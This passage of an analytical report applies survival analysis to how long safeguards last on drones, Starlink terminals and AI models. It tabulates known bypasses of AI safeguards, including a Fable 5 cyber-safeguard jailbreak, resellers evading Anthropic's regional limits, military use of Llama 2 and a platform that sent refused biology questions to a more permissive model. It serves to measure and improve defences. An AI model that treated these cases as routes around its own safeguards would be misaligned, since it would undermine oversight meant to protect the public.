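The estimates disagree partly because people time different things. *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026) reports an average of six months for the full cycle from battlefield experience to an improved design. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) counts eight phases of drone development in four years, or an average of six months per phase. Smaller updates take less time. A British air force commander quoted by Breaking Defense allowed eight weeks between versions of a system.

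The estimates are also less independent than they look. *Time Domain* (Honcharuk, 2026) reports that the gap between a new system and its countermeasure sometimes shrinks to weeks, but its source is the journalist David Kirichenko, whom CEPA also quotes. Patt credits all his examples to one researcher, Jack Watling of RUSI. The Cipher Brief complains that nobody systematically measures whether anti-drone systems keep working against an enemy who adapts. Most of the figures are therefore the impressions of well-informed people.

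Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation, is one of the few weapons with a published hit rate. Patt says that 70% of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6% did six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. Confidential Ukrainian assessments described in the Sun Journal concluded that the existing shell had "lost its potential", and the United States stopped supplying it. This supports Patt's account of a decline but doesn't confirm that it happened within six weeks.

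Some advantages last longer. In spring 2024, Ukrainian programmers spread new software that protected the radio link between pilot and drone. Russian units could no longer bring drones down by jamming that link, so they jammed the video signal instead. Schwennesen and colleagues found that the software was still widely used two years later, but video jamming remained a problem.

Lifetimes also vary from place to place. *Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe* (Matlack, Schwartz and Gill, 2025) cites a volunteer pilot who said that outdated drones remained useful in quieter sectors of the front, where they met less resistance.

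A countermeasure can also keep working but require more resources. Molloy reports that a 20-watt jamming module could be effective in 2022 and 2023, but by 2026 anything below about 50 watts per channel was often not worth using. Drones had spread from two main radio bands to a much wider range of frequencies, so a unit needed more jammers to cover them all. A record of the dates on which jamming failed would not show this increase.

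### The cases on one timeline

The same kinds of dates exist for many of the safeguards on drones, satellite terminals and AI models, though some are missing. "None known" means only that no bypass has become public.

| Safeguard | Start | First known bypass | Routine bypass | Repair | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI no-fly zones in Iraq and Syria | Late February 2017 | Early April 2017 | 2017, with modifications on sale | None known | Owners can remove the lock |
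| DJI sales halt in Russia and Ukraine | 26 April 2022 | Within a year | Within a year, through third parties | None known | Both armies still get the drones |
| DJI lock on identity broadcasts | About June 2022 | Summer 2023 | By August 2024, at service centres | New releases, which the Russian group also unlocked | Easy to remove |
| US chip export ban on Russia | Early 2022 | By 2023 | By 2023, through resellers | Blacklisting of some sellers | Chips still turn up in new weapons |
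| Starlink location limits | By September 2022 | Early 2023, by one general's account | None known | Unknown | In force at the Russian border |
| Starlink speed limit | 31 January 2026 | None known | None known | Not needed so far | In force for ordinary accounts |
| Starlink whitelist | 5 February 2026 | February 2026 | After two or three months | Ukraine blocks each scheme it finds | Russian use well below its January level |
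| Llama 2 ban on military use | 18 July 2023 | By June 2024 | From the start, as nothing blocks it | Impossible on downloaded copies | Meta exempts US agencies |
| Anthropic's regional limits | Before September 2025 | Unknown | By September 2025 | Bans, with users back within days | Resellers still get round them |
| Fable 5 cyber safeguards | 9 June 2026 | 11 June 2026 | None known | 19 days at most | New classifier blocks the reported method |
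| Claude weapons classifiers | By 10 September 2026 | None known | None known | Not needed so far | No published success rate |
| Google's pledge on weapons | June 2018 | None known | None known | Does not apply | Google withdrew it in February 2025 |

An average of the known bypass times would be a poor summary, because it would leave out every safeguard that has not failed yet.

### How to count a safeguard that still holds

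Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, such as how long patients live after an operation or light bulbs burn in a factory test. Some patients or bulbs usually outlast the study. If a patient had surgery six months ago and is still alive, a researcher knows she survived at least six months but not how much longer she will live. Statisticians call this a censored observation.

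The Starlink speed limit is a censored observation too. It came into force on 31 January 2026 and still applied to ordinary accounts in mid-October, so it has lasted at least 37 weeks. Leaving it out would discard one of the most durable safeguards and make shorter-lived ones look typical. Recording its lifetime as exactly 37 weeks would wrongly treat the last day anyone checked as the day it broke.

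In 1958 the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method that uses each censored case for as long as somebody observed it and no longer. It estimates S(t), the share of safeguards still intact at time t:

S(t) = the product, over every bypass time up to t, of (1 − d/n)

Here n is the number of safeguards that were intact and under observation just before a bypass time, and d is the number bypassed at that time. The fraction d/n is a safeguard's risk of being bypassed at that time, so 1 − d/n is its chance of staying intact.

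The chances multiply because a safeguard has to survive every earlier moment to reach a later one. If 60% of safeguards last three weeks, and half of those go on to last 17 weeks, 30% last 17 weeks. A censored safeguard counts towards n until its observation ends, then drops out without counting as a failure.

### A worked example with eight safeguards

Eight of the safeguards have dates clear enough for this calculation, though several of the dates are approximate. The calculation is this report's own illustration, not a published result.

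The makers control five of the eight safeguards remotely: the Fable 5 cyber safeguards, the Claude weapons classifiers and the three Starlink measures. The whitelist was first bypassed within three weeks of its start. The weapons classifiers had been in place for about 12 weeks by early December 2026. The last column shows the same calculation without the Starlink location limits.

| Time since start | What happened | Intact just before (n) | Bypassed (d) | S(t) | S(t) without the location limits |
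|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Fable 5 bypass | 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 3 weeks | Whitelist bypass | 4 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 12 weeks | Observation of weapons classifiers ends | 3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 17 weeks | Location-limit bypass | 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 37 weeks | Observation of speed limit ends | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

At 17 weeks only two safeguards were still under observation, and one of them failed, which halved the estimate from 0.60 to 0.30. Two of the five safeguards (40%) would be intact if the weapons classifiers had lasted beyond 17 weeks, but only one (20%) if they had failed in week 12. The Kaplan–Meier estimate lies between these figures because it gives the classifiers the same chance of failing after week 12 as the safeguards still under observation.

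The location limits are a good case to leave out because the only evidence that they were bypassed is one Ukrainian general's statement, and they kept working at the Russian border. Without them, the share of safeguards still intact at the end rises from 30% to 50%, but the median lifetime, the time by which at least half the safeguards have fallen, drops from 17 weeks to three. Leaving out one doubtful case can therefore make safeguards look stronger by one measure and weaker by another.

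A sample of five safeguards would be too small to be reliable even if every date were right. Three of the five were intact at three weeks. If the five were a random sample of all such safeguards, the 95% confidence interval for the share intact at three weeks would be about 15% to 95%.

The other three safeguards applied to products that users held themselves. The no-fly zones lasted about five weeks, the Llama 2 ban 48 weeks and DJI's lock on identity broadcasts 57 weeks. All three failed, so there are no censored cases, and the estimated share of safeguards still working drops to 67%, then 33%, then zero.

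As a result, estimated survival at 17 weeks is oddly higher for safeguards in users' hands (67%) than for those the makers control (30%). Taken at face value, this would mean that a safeguard lasts longer once its maker has lost control of it.

This is because the method counts every first bypass equally. A narrow flaw in Fable 5, which Anthropic repaired within 19 days, counts the same as altered firmware that unlocked thousands of DJI drones. Counting routine bypasses instead reverses the order. All three safeguards in users' hands became easy for ordinary users to get past, or were from the start. Of the five under remote control, only the whitelist became easy to get past, and the price of one terminal eventually passed $1,000.

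The estimates also depend on what counts as a bypass. If only a universal jailbreak counted, Fable 5 would still have been intact at three weeks, and the estimate for remotely controlled safeguards at that point would be 80% instead of 60%.

### Hidden bypasses and famous failures

The 48 weeks for Llama 2 end when Chinese researchers published a paper, but they must have broken the rule earlier. That unknown date alone could reverse the comparison. If they first fine-tuned the model for military use four weeks after its release, the estimate for safeguards in users' hands would fall to 33% by week five, well below the 60% for the remotely controlled ones.

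Such errors probably affect the two groups differently. Makers can notice misuse on their own networks but not on an offline drone or a downloaded model, so safeguards on products that users run themselves tend to look intact for longer than they were.

A remotely controlled safeguard can also seem more durable than it is. A weapons developer who got past Claude's new classifiers would have no reason to announce it, so 12 weeks without a reported failure may mean that the classifiers are strong or only that any failures went unreported.

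A safeguard can also end because the company withdraws it. Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons lasted six years and eight months before Google dropped it in February 2025. For anyone who relied on the pledge, counting the withdrawal as a failure makes more sense than treating it as censored, since the protection ended either way. Censoring would also imply that the pledge could still have been bypassed later, when it no longer existed. However, counting the withdrawal as a failure would group withdrawals with bypasses, which need different remedies because better engineering doesn't stop a company from changing its mind.

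The choice of cases probably makes safeguards look weaker than they are. Journalists have more reason to write about a safeguard that failed than about one that still works. Suppose 100 safeguards exist and 10 fail within a year. If the press covers all 10 failures but only 2 of the 90 that held, a researcher who relies on the press will calculate a failure rate of 83% (10 of 12) when the true rate is 10%. The eight safeguards in the worked example come from well-known cases and could easily have this bias.

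Some of the eight safeguards are also related. Three involve Starlink in the same war, and two involve DJI. SpaceX introduced the speed limit and the whitelist within a week of each other, so the same Russian units faced both, and any success against one might have helped them against the other. Because these five safeguards share makers and opponents, they provide less evidence than five unrelated ones would.

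### Calendar time and effort

Calendar time includes periods when nobody is attacking, such as the four years between the discovery of a way to switch off DJI's identity broadcasts and the method's wide use in Ukraine. It can also leave out work done before launch. Testers had already spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, so the two days counted afterward are a poor measure of how much work it took to find a flaw.

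Honcharuk proposes judging military decisions by how long the enemy takes to find a response. This works in a war where both armies constantly work on each other's equipment, because calendar time then roughly tracks effort. It works much less well for a consumer product. Ten engineers who each work 40 hours a week on a lock put in 2,000 hours in five weeks, while a hobbyist with four hours a week would need almost ten years.

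The Kaplan–Meier formula also works with hours of effort in place of weeks. If expert testers break a model's safeguards after seven hours, the model counts as a failure at seven hours. If they give up after ten hours without success, it counts as censored at ten. The UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI already collect this kind of data, so an estimate for AI models could use planned tests instead of the cases that reach the news. The testers would need to publish their failed attempts and attack each model with similar skill.

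Nobody has such figures for armies. Outsiders do not know how many Russian programmers worked on DJI's firmware or for how long. Even good figures for effort would not show how many people are willing to make it.

### From drones to hosted models

Timelines from the battlefield do not carry over directly to hosted models, because both users and makers can act faster when the software runs on the maker's computers. Russian technicians had to convert DJI drones one by one, whereas thousands of people can copy a jailbreak within hours of its publication. The first bypass may therefore become routine almost at once, but the maker can also block it for every user at the same time.

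Attackers also lack the privacy of an offline drone's owner, because the company trying to stop them receives every attempt. This should slow determined users down, although professional testers have still bypassed safeguards in hours.

A hosted safeguard can also fail and recover many times, and a survival curve that stops at the first failure ignores this. A better measure is the share of time during which the safeguard works:

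share of time protected = average time to bypass ÷ (average time to bypass + average time until the fix)

Suppose users take 30 days on average to find a way past a classifier, and the maker takes 19 days to fix it each time. The classifier then works 61% of the time. With a one-day fix, it works 97% of the time. But the classifier is also unprotected while a bypass goes undetected. If each bypass goes undetected for 30 days before the one-day fix, the share falls to 49%, so fast repairs help much less when detection is slow. For an open-weight model, whose safeguards the maker can't repair after release, the share shrinks towards zero.

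Some battlefield evidence suggests that quick repairs matter for hardware too. Patt reports that Ukrainian units with their own programmers had about 50% efficiency with their drones, while units that waited for companies to change the software struggled to reach 20%. The first group may also have had better pilots or more money, so programming may not explain the whole difference.

The attackers' habits probably carry over better than the durations. The reseller's platform sent refused biology questions to a more permissive model, much as the Russian units switched to jamming video. A survival curve would count the original protection as intact in both cases.
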